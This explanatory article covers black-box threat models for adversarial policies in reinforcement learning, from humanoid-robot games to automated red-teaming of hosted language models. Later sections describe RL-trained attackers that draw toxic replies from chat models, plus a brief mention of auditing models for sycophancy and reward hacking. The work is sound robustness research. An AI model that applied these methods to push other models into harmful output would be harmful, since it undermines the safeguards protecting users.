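# Strict and relaxed black-box threat models for adversarial policies

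## How an adversarial policy is trained against a fixed victim

An adversarial policy is an agent that has learned, by trial and error, to make another trained agent, the victim, fail. The victim might be a simulated robot or a program that plays a game, and it does not learn during the attack. The attacker plays against it for millions of time steps and keeps the behavior that makes it lose. Researchers run such attacks mainly as tests, since an agent can do well against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that people find only by searching for it.

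The conclusions that can be drawn from such a test depend on its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. Most papers call their attacks black-box because the attacker cannot read the victim's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network), but the label covers very different attackers. Some receive the victim's training rewards or its estimates of how well it is doing, some first train a copy of the victim, and others have little more than the result of each game.

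### The game and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make a sequence of decisions by rewarding it for good outcomes. One game used to train such agents is You Shall Not Pass, from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* by Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017). Two humanoid robots start face to face in a physics simulator. The runner has to reach a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker has to stop it. Each play of the game, called an episode, ends when the runner crosses the line or time runs out. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), uses a version with a limit of 500 steps.

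The *state* is everything the simulator needs to compute the next moment, such as the position and speed of every joint in both bodies. Each robot receives only part of the state, called its *observation*, which consists of its own joint angles, joint velocities and contact forces, plus its opponent's position and joint angles. The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, which in this game is a command to each of the body's 17 driven joints. The policy here is a small neural network that outputs a bell curve over possible commands. The robot draws a command at random from that curve, so the same observation can lead to slightly different movements.

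A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a step. The runner gets +1000 for reaching the line and −1000 for failing. The blocker gets −1000 if the runner gets through, +1000 if it stops the runner and is still standing at the end, and 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen over. Rewards of this kind are *sparse*: they arrive only when the episode ends. A humanoid that cannot yet walk would almost never win by accident, so Bansal and colleagues began training with a *dense* reward, paid at every step, and phased it out. The runner earned points for forward speed and for staying upright, and lost points for effort, hard impacts and distance from the goal. With $s_t$ for this dense reward and $R$ for the final result, the reward at step $t$ of an episode of length $T$ was

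$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

where $\alpha_t$ fell to zero over the first 500 rounds of training. Someone who watches the finished runner can see whether it wins, but cannot see this formula.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.995 for these robots. A *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. The value is high for a runner on its feet with open ground ahead and low for one that has begun to topple.

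These pieces make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a single agent in an environment. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

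You Shall Not Pass has two agents, so it needs a slightly larger model, the *two-player Markov game*. Both players act at once, each with its own actions and rewards, and the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ depends on the actions of both the adversary ($\alpha$) and the victim ($\nu$). If one player's gain always equals the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

### Why fixing the victim makes the problem easier

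Suppose the attacker controls the blocker and wants the runner to fail. The result of each movement the blocker makes depends on the physics and on what the runner does at the same moment. If the runner is still learning, its responses change over time, so a block that worked earlier may stop working.

Now freeze the runner. In state $s$ it chooses action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$, and this probability never changes. The attacker can therefore average the game's transition function over the runner's possible actions:

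$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

For continuous joint commands, the sum becomes an integral. The runner's action does not appear on the left-hand side, so from the blocker's point of view the runner is part of the environment, like the floor or gravity. Averaging the reward in the same way leaves a single-agent Markov decision process. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used this reduction for the first attacks of this kind.

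The attacker cannot write down $T_\alpha$ because it depends on the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, which is unknown even to an attacker who knows the simulator perfectly. If the dynamics were known and the number of states were small, the attacker could compute the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning exists largely for problems that don't meet these conditions, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The learner needs only samples. It takes an action, observes the resulting state and reward, and adjusts its policy. Each step of play against the victim supplies one sample, so the attacker can train without looking inside the victim's network.

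The argument assumes that the victim stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. The formula also assumes a victim without memory, which holds for the runner in You Shall Not Pass, but some victims in related games have recurrent networks that carry information from step to step. For these victims, the state should strictly include the hidden memory, which the attacker cannot see, but the same training procedure still runs. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) still trains an attacker against a fixed victim, and uses language models to write the attacker's reward.

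### Two routes to the victim

One way to attack the runner is to control the blocker, and $T_\alpha$ above is the transition function for this attack. The attacker changes the true state of the shared environment by moving the blocker, and the runner observes the change through its usual inputs.

The other route leaves the blocker alone and tampers with what the runner observes. The attacker might shift the reported angle of the blocker's elbow by a few degrees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give a formal model of this case. Their illustration is a car with a faulty GPS reading: the car plans its route from the wrong position, but it drives from the right one. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the victim's input, the transition function becomes

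$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, \delta) = \sum_{a} \pi_\nu(a \mid s+\delta)\, P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker's choice affects the next state only through the victim's policy, and the environment still transitions from the true state $s$. The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the perturbation small. Without it, the attacker could feed the victim any observation, and the victim's failure would not be very informative.

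This second route is the older one in deep reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that small changes to the screen image made trained Atari players fail, but it computed those changes with white-box access to the victim's network. A learned attacker does not need this access. Here too, a fixed victim and its environment form a single Markov decision process, in which the attacker's action is the false observation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this to train the attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, which has no neural network, an agent crosses a small grid by a route that is optimal when it sees its position correctly. An attacker who may report only a neighbouring square can repeatedly steer it into a trap. The weakness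 can therefore lie in the policy itself rather than in a network that overreacts to odd inputs.

The two routes differ in where the attacker's reward comes from. In a competitive game, both players can see the result, so the attacker can train to win. An attacker who perturbs observations has no score of its own, so Zhang et al. (2021) give it the negative of the victim's reward, $-r_t$, at every step. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that learn a visual model of their world, describes an attacker with the same objective. This works well in the laboratory, where the experimenter trained the victim and has its reward function, but an outsider would have to obtain $r_t$ some other way.

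### The training algorithm

Most of these attacks use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, roughly how much better things went than the value function predicted. It then changes the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less so. A large change based on one batch can ruin a policy, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new and old probability and maximises

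$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

with $c$ typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, pushing it further gains nothing. This lets the algorithm reuse each batch for several updates. Across seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. The value function in an attack with PPO belongs to the attacker, which learns it from its own games. It predicts the attacker's return, and the attacker can build it without access to the victim's value function.

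### The founding experiment

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from the trained networks that Bansal and colleagues had published. These agents had learned by self-play, each practising against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. This training should produce robust players, which is partly why they were interesting targets. The attackers could play against a victim without limit and see its actions, but they did not use its weights or activations.

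In You Shall Not Pass, the victim was the runner. The attacker controlled the blocker and trained with PPO for 20 million steps, under 3% of the number used to train the victims. Its reward was sparse, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, with no dense reward early in training. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The 20 million steps exclude the work of choosing the training settings, which involved some manual tuning and a random search of 100 configurations on two other games, Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans.

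For each victim, the team trained five attackers that differed only in their random seed and tested the best one over 1,000 games. In You Shall Not Pass, it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent, a blocker from the original self-play. Choosing the best of five is fair because a real attacker would do the same, but a single training run should be expected to win less than 86%. Zheng and colleagues later re-ran the attack and reached 59.64%.

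The adversarial blocker wins by dropping to the ground in a contorted position at the start and staying there, and the runner falls over without being touched. Self-play gave the blocker little incentive to learn this behaviour, because under the original scoring a fallen blocker earned 0 even when it stopped the runner. Gleave and colleagues instead count the game as a win for the blocker whenever the runner fails to reach the finish line.

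The runner generally copes with unfamiliar opponents but fails against a posture that training has selected to beat it. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all were also unfamiliar to the runner, yet each won less than 1% of games. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, where these two baselines won 30% to 50% of the time in some match-ups.

A second test asked whether the adversary works through what the victim observes or by physically getting in its way. The team built a "masked" runner, identical to the original except that its input for the blocker's position was fixed at a value from a typical starting pose. The masked runner did worse against the normal opponent, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary's physical behavior had not changed, so the attack must depend on what the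 runner observes. The results also show that these players have no single order of strength. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) compares the relation to rock-paper-scissors. This is a problem for self-play, which assumes that beating stronger and stronger opponents leads to a player who beats them all.

The team also examined the victim's network after the attack. They fitted a statistical model to the network's activations during games against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations in other games were under that model. Activations were least probable against the adversary and only slightly more probable against the random opponent. This fits the idea that the adversary puts the victim in unfamiliar situations. But the random opponent did so almost as much and hardly ever won, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the adversary's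 success.

Results elsewhere were more mixed. In Sumo Humans, a player loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than the best self-play opponents did. The attack did poorly when four-legged "ant" bodies replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of its observation. This fits the results, since the victim observes 24 position values for a humanoid opponent and 15 for an ant. But the two bodies also differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues had already noticed that an ant acting at random is a decent sumo opponent, while a humanoid acting at random cannot stay on its feet.

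The obvious defence is to train the victim some more, this time against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did so for another 20 million steps in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. One that met each of them in half of its games held up better, though the normal blocker now beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%. (The paper's figures for the original match-ups vary by a point from place to place.)

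The team then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners in the same way. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. They won differently, by lying flat and tripping the runner. Gleave still takes the change as a sign that the retrained runners are meaningfully more robust, since confusing them from a distance no longer worked.

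## What a strict black-box attacker may and may not know

The label "black-box" covers very different attackers, so Zheng and colleagues narrow it by listing what a black-box attacker must do without. They call an attack that meets all of these restrictions "unrelaxed", which means the same as "strict".

### The list

A strict attacker does not know:

- the hyperparameters of the victim's training, meaning settings such as the learning rate or the discount factor
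- the rewards the victim received in training, or the value function it learned from them
- the architecture of the victim's network, its parameters, or its activations while it runs

All of this would be useful to an attacker. It could use the parameters to compute which small change to an input would change the victim's action the most. Activations can show how the victim is reacting before its body moves. A sudden drop in the victim's value function shows that something the attacker just did worked. Training rewards give similar feedback one step at a time. The hyperparameters and architecture matter mainly to someone who wants to train a close copy of the victim.

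According to Zheng and colleagues, every earlier black-box adversarial policy already worked without the victim's hyperparameters, architecture, parameters or activations. The disagreement is over whether the attacker may use the victim's training rewards and value function. Zheng and colleagues say the founding experiment, by Gleave and colleagues, withheld these too, although Gleave and colleagues explicitly rule out only "white-box information such as weights or activations". Their attack never uses the victim's training rewards or value function, so it qualifies as strict black-box whether or not the definition forbids them.

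### What the attacker still has

The list restricts the attacker's knowledge but still leaves the attacker a good deal of power. At every step, the attacker can obtain the current state of the environment, which in a two-player game means the state of both players. An ordinary player gets less information. For example, the blocker in You Shall Not Pass does not normally observe the runner's joint velocities or contact forces.

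The attacker can either control the opponent or add a bounded perturbation to the victim's input. Perturbing the input requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to intercept and replace what the victim observes at each step. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues) estimates that breaking into a game server to do this would typically take professional hackers tens of thousands of hours, so it studies only attackers who control an opponent. An attack on observations can strictly limit what the attacker knows and still need access that few outsiders would have.

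The list doesn't limit the number of interactions. Zheng and colleagues allowed 5 million samples for each attack in their sparse-reward locomotion tasks. The founding experiment used 20 million steps, which is at least 40,000 games of You Shall Not Pass, since each game lasts at most 500 steps.

Finally, the victim stays fixed throughout. Wu and colleagues give a practical reason for this, in addition to safety validation. A company that runs a game-playing agent online can retrain the agent on games it lost, but not after every match, because retraining needs many games and can make the agent worse against ordinary players. The attacker can therefore rely on a fixed victim only until the company's next update.

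### The surrogate reward

An attacker without the victim's rewards needs something else to minimise. Zheng and colleagues use a surrogate reward that records only whether the victim completes its task:

$$\hat r^{\,\nu} = \mathbb{1}[\text{the victim succeeds}].$$

Success means running far enough, reaching a target position or winning the game. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises

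$$J(\pi_\alpha) = -\sum_s d^{\pi_\alpha}(s)\,\hat r^{\,\nu}(s),$$

where $d^{\pi_\alpha}(s)$ describes how often play visits state $s$ when this attacker meets the fixed victim. In a game with one result per episode, the sum is simply the victim's win rate, and the attack success rate is $1 + J$.

Minimising success is not the same as minimising the victim's true return. Take an invented robot that earns one point for every metre it moves forward and loses one for every metre it moves backward. It succeeds if it covers 10 metres. Three attacks on it might turn out like this:

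| What the attack does to the robot | Success rate | Average training return |
|---|---|---|
| It always stops after 9 metres | 0% | 9 |
| It always falls over at the start | 0% | 0 |
| Half the time it runs 30 metres backward, otherwise it covers 10 metres | 50% | −10 |

Stopping the robot at 9 metres and knocking it over at the start are equally good attacks by the surrogate reward. Sending it backward half the time is the worst of the three by that measure but the best by the training return. Both rankings are valid, but if the robot's job is to deliver a parcel 10 metres away, the success rate describes the damage better than the training return, which the developer chose to make learning easier. However, the surrogate provides much less information, because an attacker that has never made the victim fail gets the same result every time and has nothing to learn from.

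Results from two papers can be compared, though they weren't designed for it. SA-RL, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, receives the negative of the victim's training reward. Zheng and colleagues later re-ran it with their surrogate reward on publicly released victims. The two papers have matching scores without an attack and matching perturbation limits, so the victims appear to be the same. The table gives the victims' average episode reward, where lower means a stronger attack.

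| Simulated robot | No attack | SA-RL with the training reward | SA-RL with the surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 636 | 80 |
| Walker | 4472 | 1086 | 1253 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | −660 | 0 |
| Ant | 5687 | −872 | 351 |

With the training reward, the attacker drove HalfCheetah and Ant backward, which pushed their scores below zero. An attacker with the surrogate has no reason to go that far, since a robot that stands still has already failed. This fits the invented example. On Hopper, however, the surrogate attack did far more damage, so the training reward does not always produce the stronger attack. The comparison is also rough because the two teams trained and tuned their attacks separately. In addition, the HalfCheetah score of 0 has no spread over 300 episodes, which is odd for a reward that penalizes effort, and the two papers may not compute the score in the same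 way.

In zero-sum games the gap mostly closes. In You Shall Not Pass, where the runner ends with plus or minus 1000, a runner that wins with probability $p$ has an expected final reward of

$$1000\,p - 1000\,(1-p) = 2000\,p - 1000.$$

The reward falls whenever the win rate $p$ falls, so an attacker that minimises the win rate also minimises the reward. The runner's dense reward ended early in its training, so it does not affect this result.

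Small differences remain. With a discount factor of 0.995, a win after 100 steps is worth about 0.61 of its full value at the start of the game, and a win after 500 steps only about 0.08. Slowing the runner down therefore lowers its discounted return even if it still wins. A surrogate based only on whether the victim won also counts a draw as a success for the attacker, whereas Gleave and colleagues penalised their attacker for draws.

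*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argues that most real games are not exactly zero-sum. Designers often give both players the same reward for a draw, or add intermediate rewards that encourage natural movement and discourage rule-breaking. In such games, an attacker can raise its own reward without lowering the victim's.

### The argument for withholding rewards

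Zheng and colleagues justify the ban on rewards and value functions in a few lines. Set out in full, with one premise that they leave unstated, the argument runs:

1. The attack takes place when the victim is already deployed.
2. A deployed agent uses only its policy network. The rewards and the value function belong to training.
3. An attacker can know only what the deployed agent uses. (This is the unstated premise.)
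4. So the attacker knows neither the rewards nor the value function.

This kind of attack, by definition, targets a victim that is already deployed. Many agents run only the policy network in deployment, but not all do. In deep Q-learning, which Wu and colleagues describe as background, the agent estimates the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest value, so it still needs its value function in deployment. In many PPO agents, the policy and value networks share layers. A strict attacker still cannot read the values in these cases, but only because it cannot see inside the network that holds them.

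The weakest premise is the unstated one, that if nobody computes the reward during deployment, nobody outside knows it. Many tasks have public reward functions, including those for the benchmark robots in the table above, yet Zheng and colleagues hide these rewards from the strict attacker. The attacker already sees the full state, so with the published formula it could compute most of the reward, such as the part that rewards forward speed. To compute the penalty for effort, it would also need the victim's actions.

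The ban is therefore a rule of the test, but it can still be sensible because the victims stand in for products whose rewards are private. Zheng and colleagues point out that a training reward may contain complicated shaping terms, such as penalties on actions and contact forces. An outsider can guess that a delivery robot's developer rewarded progress and penalised hard impacts, but not how heavily the developer weighted each.

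Guo and colleagues raise a different objection, that players can see the score. They let their attacker know the victim's reward at every step and defend this as realistic. In their view, the reward depends on the result of each round and on statistics such as enemies killed and resources collected in the strategy game StarCraft II, and "this information is always available for each player of the game". This argument is convincing for the result but less so for the statistics, because in ordinary play StarCraft II hides most of what an opponent does outside a player's field of view. A visible score may also differ from the training reward, as it did for the runner early in its training.

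The best test is probably where the attacker got the information. An attacker that reads a public scoreboard is using something it observed, which the list does not forbid. If the experimenter gives it the victim's training reward directly, the attack is relaxed. The visible score and the training reward can be the same if the developer trained the victim only on that score. Guo and colleagues' attack is then strict in practice, and Zheng and colleagues consider it the same as the founding attack in zero-sum games anyway.

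The victim's value function is easier to keep secret than its rewards, since no scoreboard displays it. But withholding it achieves little if the attacker can observe the rewards, because the attacker can estimate the value function from them. Guo and colleagues withhold the victim's value function from their attacker, which trains its own network to predict the victim's future reward.

### Told, built and read at run time

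The term "black-box" reveals little about what an attacker knows. The workshop paper *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts earlier black-box attacks by what they need. Some attackers imitate the victim, others know its environment and train a new agent there, and others query the victim during the attack to see how its output changes. None of these attackers reads the victim's parameters, but they have little else in common.

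The strict list covers what the attacker is told, which is a separate question from what it builds from its own observations and when it needs each piece of information.

Wu and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot read the victim's network but can see what the victim observes and does. The attacker uses these records to train a surrogate victim, a network that imitates the real one. It may read every parameter and activation of the surrogate, because the surrogate belongs to the attacker and contains only what the attacker could infer from the victim's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues agree that Wu and colleagues share their threat model, but they object to the extra training, which they think helps very little.

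This leaves open how the attacker gets its records. The strict list does not mention the victim's observations or actions, while Gleave and colleagues assume the attacker can access the actions. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone can identify an action from its effect, such as the opponent moving up. That works for a game like Pong, but a humanoid's action is a set of commands to 17 joints, and a spectator sees only the resulting movement. In a simulator the attacker can receive the commands directly, but an outsider would have to reconstruct them.

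An attacker can also make a surrogate victim by training a new agent on the same task. Under the strict definition, the attacker cannot know the victim's reward function, so it has to write its own, and the resulting agent may resemble the victim less.

An attacker may need more information while it trains than when it carries out the finished attack. When Zheng and colleagues refer to "training-time rewards", they mean the victim's training, not the attacker's. SA-RL needs the victim's reward only while the attacker is learning. Once trained, the attacker takes in the current state and outputs a perturbation, which it could do even if the victim's rewards were hidden. Guo and colleagues suggest that if the rewards are hidden in the real game, an attacker could train in another environment where they are visible and then transfer the result. The attacker needs the environment's state, however,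 at every step of the attack.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the widest gap between what the attacker can do during training and what it can do in the finished attack. While training to attack a team of cooperating agents, the attacker can take over an agent's actions completely, which the paper compares to a driver taking the wheel of a self-driving car. In the finished attack, it can only alter what an agent observes. Describing only the finished attack would make the attacker look much weaker than it was during training.

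### The main attacks compared

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) also attacks cooperating teams, and gives its attacker less than the strict definition allows. The table compares this attack with the others. None of the attackers in the table has access to the victim's architecture, parameters, activations or value function. Zheng and colleagues report that Gong and colleagues' attack uses the victim's value function, so it is not strict and the table omits it.

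| Attack | What reward signal it gets | What it sees of the victim | What it builds, apart from its own policy | Strict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Win or loss | Game state and the victim's actions | Nothing further | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | The victim's training reward, negated | The victim's true state | Nothing further | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Its own game reward | The victim's observations and actions | A surrogate victim and a model of how the state changes | Yes |
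| Guo and colleagues | Its own reward and the victim's | The game, from its own side | An estimate of the victim's value function | Only if the victim's reward is public |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether the victim succeeds | Full state | A record of the states it has visited | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The team's reward, negated | Observations and actions, with control of actions during training | Surrogate victims | No |
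| Andam and colleagues | None | The team's observations, or nothing at all | A model that predicts one agent's observations from the others' | Yes |

Chen and colleagues call their setting "strict black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot access the agents' training algorithm or network architecture and can alter only their observations. They criticise an earlier method for using a value function, which they say is unavailable in strict black-box situations. Yet their attacker learns from the negative of the team's reward, which Zheng and colleagues would not allow. Andam and colleagues list the rewards and the environment among the things this attacker knows.

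Other terms for what the attacker knows are also used inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues write that SA-RL "relaxed" an assumption and so has a "weaker threat model", meaning that its attacker knows more. Andam and colleagues use "weaker knowledge assumptions" to mean that the attacker knows less, and they describe black-box settings in general as allowing "more relaxed assumptions". The confusion arises because an assumption can either limit the attacker's knowledge or grant it knowledge, so relaxing one can leave the attacker knowing more or less. A reader comparing two papers has to check what information each attacker receives.

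### A hosted language model as the victim

The strict definition comes from robots and games, and it fits less well when the victim is a language model that a company runs on its own servers. Outsiders can send the model text and read its reply. Zheng and colleagues suggest treating red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, as a two-player game in which the target model, such as GPT-4, is the victim and a second language model is the adversarial policy.

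A strict black-box attacker has no access to the target model's architecture, parameters, activations or hyperparameters. Developers of commercial models usually keep these private, whereas experiments on benchmark robots withhold them by design. The attacker also may not see the target's training rewards, but this hardly matters. Developers train many chat models with rewards, for instance from human ratings, but an attacker who wants a toxic reply can judge the replies for itself without knowing those rewards. A model trained only to predict text has no such rewards.

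Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, set the problem up in this way. Their red-team model $\pi$ receives an instruction or a piece of text $z$ and writes a prompt $x$. The target replies with $y$, and a separate classifier scores the reply for toxicity, $R(y)$. The red-team model learns by PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

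The term with $\beta$ keeps the prompts close to what an ordinary language model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would write, so they do not turn into gibberish. The logarithm rewards randomness, and each $B_i$ rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or in meaning. Hong and colleagues argue that without these additions, the red-team model finds a few prompts that work and keeps repeating them. Everything in the formula comes from the attacker's own models and the text exchanged with the target.

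In a first test, the red-team model and the target were both GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The red-team model added a few words to the start of a film review, and the target continued the text. The new method drew about as many toxic replies as earlier reinforcement learning methods, but its prompts were much more varied. On targets trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies than the earlier methods and its prompts were again more varied. It also drew toxic replies from a version of LLaMA2 that its developers had trained on human preferences to avoid such replies.

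*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the researchers behind the strict definition, takes up the same problem and calls it auditing. It describes the target as a model that the auditor reaches only through "the provided service", and no longer lists training rewards or a value function among the things withheld. The auditor has its own objective $r(s,o)$, a function of the prompt $s$ and the reply $o$. The auditor scores in one task when the reply contains any name from a chosen set, and in the other when a non-toxic prompt gets a toxic reply.

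A novelty bonus encourages the auditor to use words it has rarely used. The method represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector. From this vector, two networks predict the outputs of two fixed random networks, and large errors indicate an unfamiliar word. The method resets one predictor after each batch of prompts and keeps training the other, so the bonus reflects both recent and long-term use. The vectors come from the auditor's own network, and Zheng and colleagues note that the method does not need vectors from the target's. The auditor therefore learns nothing about the target except its replies.

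The auditor was again GPT-2, and training updated only its last two blocks of layers. Against Llama-3-8B, a far larger model, it elicited a toxic reply to a non-toxic prompt in about half of its attempts after roughly 10,000 queries, and in more than 80% after about 15,000. It also outperformed an adapted version of Hong and colleagues' method. These query counts are far lower than the millions of steps in the robot games, though each query returns a whole passage of text.

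The results depend on how the auditor measures toxicity, which is by checking whether a text contains a word from a fixed list. CALM uses this list instead of a neural classifier because an adversary might fool a classifier, but the list misses a lot of harmful text. Some of the paper's example prompts already accuse a named politician of a crime and still pass as non-toxic because they contain no listed word. So the gap between a surrogate reward and the real goal reappears in the attacker's own measure of harm. The targets were open-weight models, which anyone can download, but CALM treats them as hosted services, just as the robot experiments hide rewards that anyone could look up.

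An attacker on a real hosted model would also lack some of what the strict definition grants. The company can change the model at any time, so the victim may not stay fixed. It can charge for queries, limit them or block an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts. It may also add hidden instructions to the conversation, so the attacker may not see the full state. But the attacker has more freedom over the input than in either kind of robot attack. It writes the whole message, with no bound $\varepsilon$ on how far the message may depart from an ordinary one, and it imposes the penalty for unnatural text on itself.

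*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) shows that the outcome of an audit can also depend on what the auditor is given beforehand. In its experiments, language models audit other language models for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), across four pairs of auditor and target. The auditor sometimes receives extra material, either a codebase to make its tests more realistic or transcripts of the target's behaviour on related benchmarks. The strict list forbids neither, so two strict auditors can start with very different knowledge of the target.

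## Attacks that use the victim's rewards, value estimates or internal outputs

An attacker that learns only from wins and losses gets one number per game. In You Shall Not Pass, it must use that number to work out which of up to 500 joint commands helped bring the runner down. The victim's rewards and value estimates make this easier because they change from step to step. If the runner stumbles at step 40 but still reaches the line, the estimate from a good value function drops at that step, while the final result doesn't reflect the stumble.

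The following quantity measures how a single step went for the victim:

$$\delta^\nu_t = r^\nu_t + \gamma V^\nu(s_{t+1}) - V^\nu(s_t).$$

A negative $\delta^\nu_t$ means that the step went worse for the victim than its value function predicted. Over a whole game the intermediate values cancel, if the value after the last step counts as zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \delta^\nu_t = G^\nu_0 - V^\nu(s_0).$$

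The victim's value function spreads the total damage over the steps that caused it, without changing the total. PPO does the same with the attacker's own value function, but the attacker has to learn that function from scratch and may have lost every game it learns from.

### Training on the negated reward

SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' attack on a robot's observations, needs only the victim's reward. At each training step, the attacker receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the limit $\varepsilon$. The program stores the step with the negated reward $-r_t$, and PPO updates the attacker's policy after each batch.

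The attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ but not the victim's action, so the formal version averages the reward over the actions the victim might have taken:

$$\hat R(s,\delta,s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi_\nu(a\mid s+\delta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi_\nu(a\mid s+\delta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

The fraction is the victim's average reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A perturbation beyond the limit incurs a large penalty, so the best attacker never chooses one. Under mild conditions this decision process has an optimal policy, which lowers the victim's reward as much as any attacker within the limit can. PPO only approximates this policy, so the victim's true worst-case reward may be lower than the reported score.

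Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with attacks that use the victim's parameters. One, which computes the perturbation that changes the victim's action the most, cut HalfCheetah's average reward from 7117 to 1836, while SA-RL cut it to −660. Another follows the gradient of a critic (a learned value function) and did less damage than random noise on two of the four robots. On HalfCheetah, it left the reward at 5761, compared with 5486 for noise. These attacks work one step at a time, and a large change of action now may do little harm later, whereas SA-RL learns from whole episodes. SA-RL also benefited from tuning, since the paper reports its best result over several training settings.

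A dense reward does not always make training easier. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that against a team of cooperating agents, the negated reward gives the attacker mostly negative feedback at the start and makes it hard for its training to converge.

An agent's developer already has its training reward, and can use SA-RL to make the agent more robust. Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the attacker against the agent and the agent against the attacker, and they give the agent memory. In the small grid where false positions steered an agent into a trap, a policy that remembered earlier observations and actions almost eliminated the attacker's effect. On the robots, the strongest version combined alternating training, memory and a penalty on actions that change sharply with small changes in the input. Ant's average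 reward under the strongest attack the team found rose from −872 to 3765, while its reward without an attack fell slightly, from 5687 to 5359.

### Games in which both players can gain

The founding attack by Gleave and colleagues controls an opponent and simply maximises that opponent's own reward. Guo and colleagues maximise the gap between the two players' values instead:

$$J(\theta) = V^\alpha_{\pi_\theta}(s) - V^\nu_{\pi_\theta}(s),$$

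where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the adversarial policy.

In a zero-sum game $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$, so $J = 2V^\alpha$ and the two attacks have the same goal. Their goals can differ when both players can gain at once. For example, in a hypothetical strategy game, players earn points for gathering resources. If the attacker gathers peacefully, both players end with 10 points. If it raids its opponent, it ends with 6 and the victim with 1. An attacker that maximises its own points will gather, while one that maximises the gap will raid.

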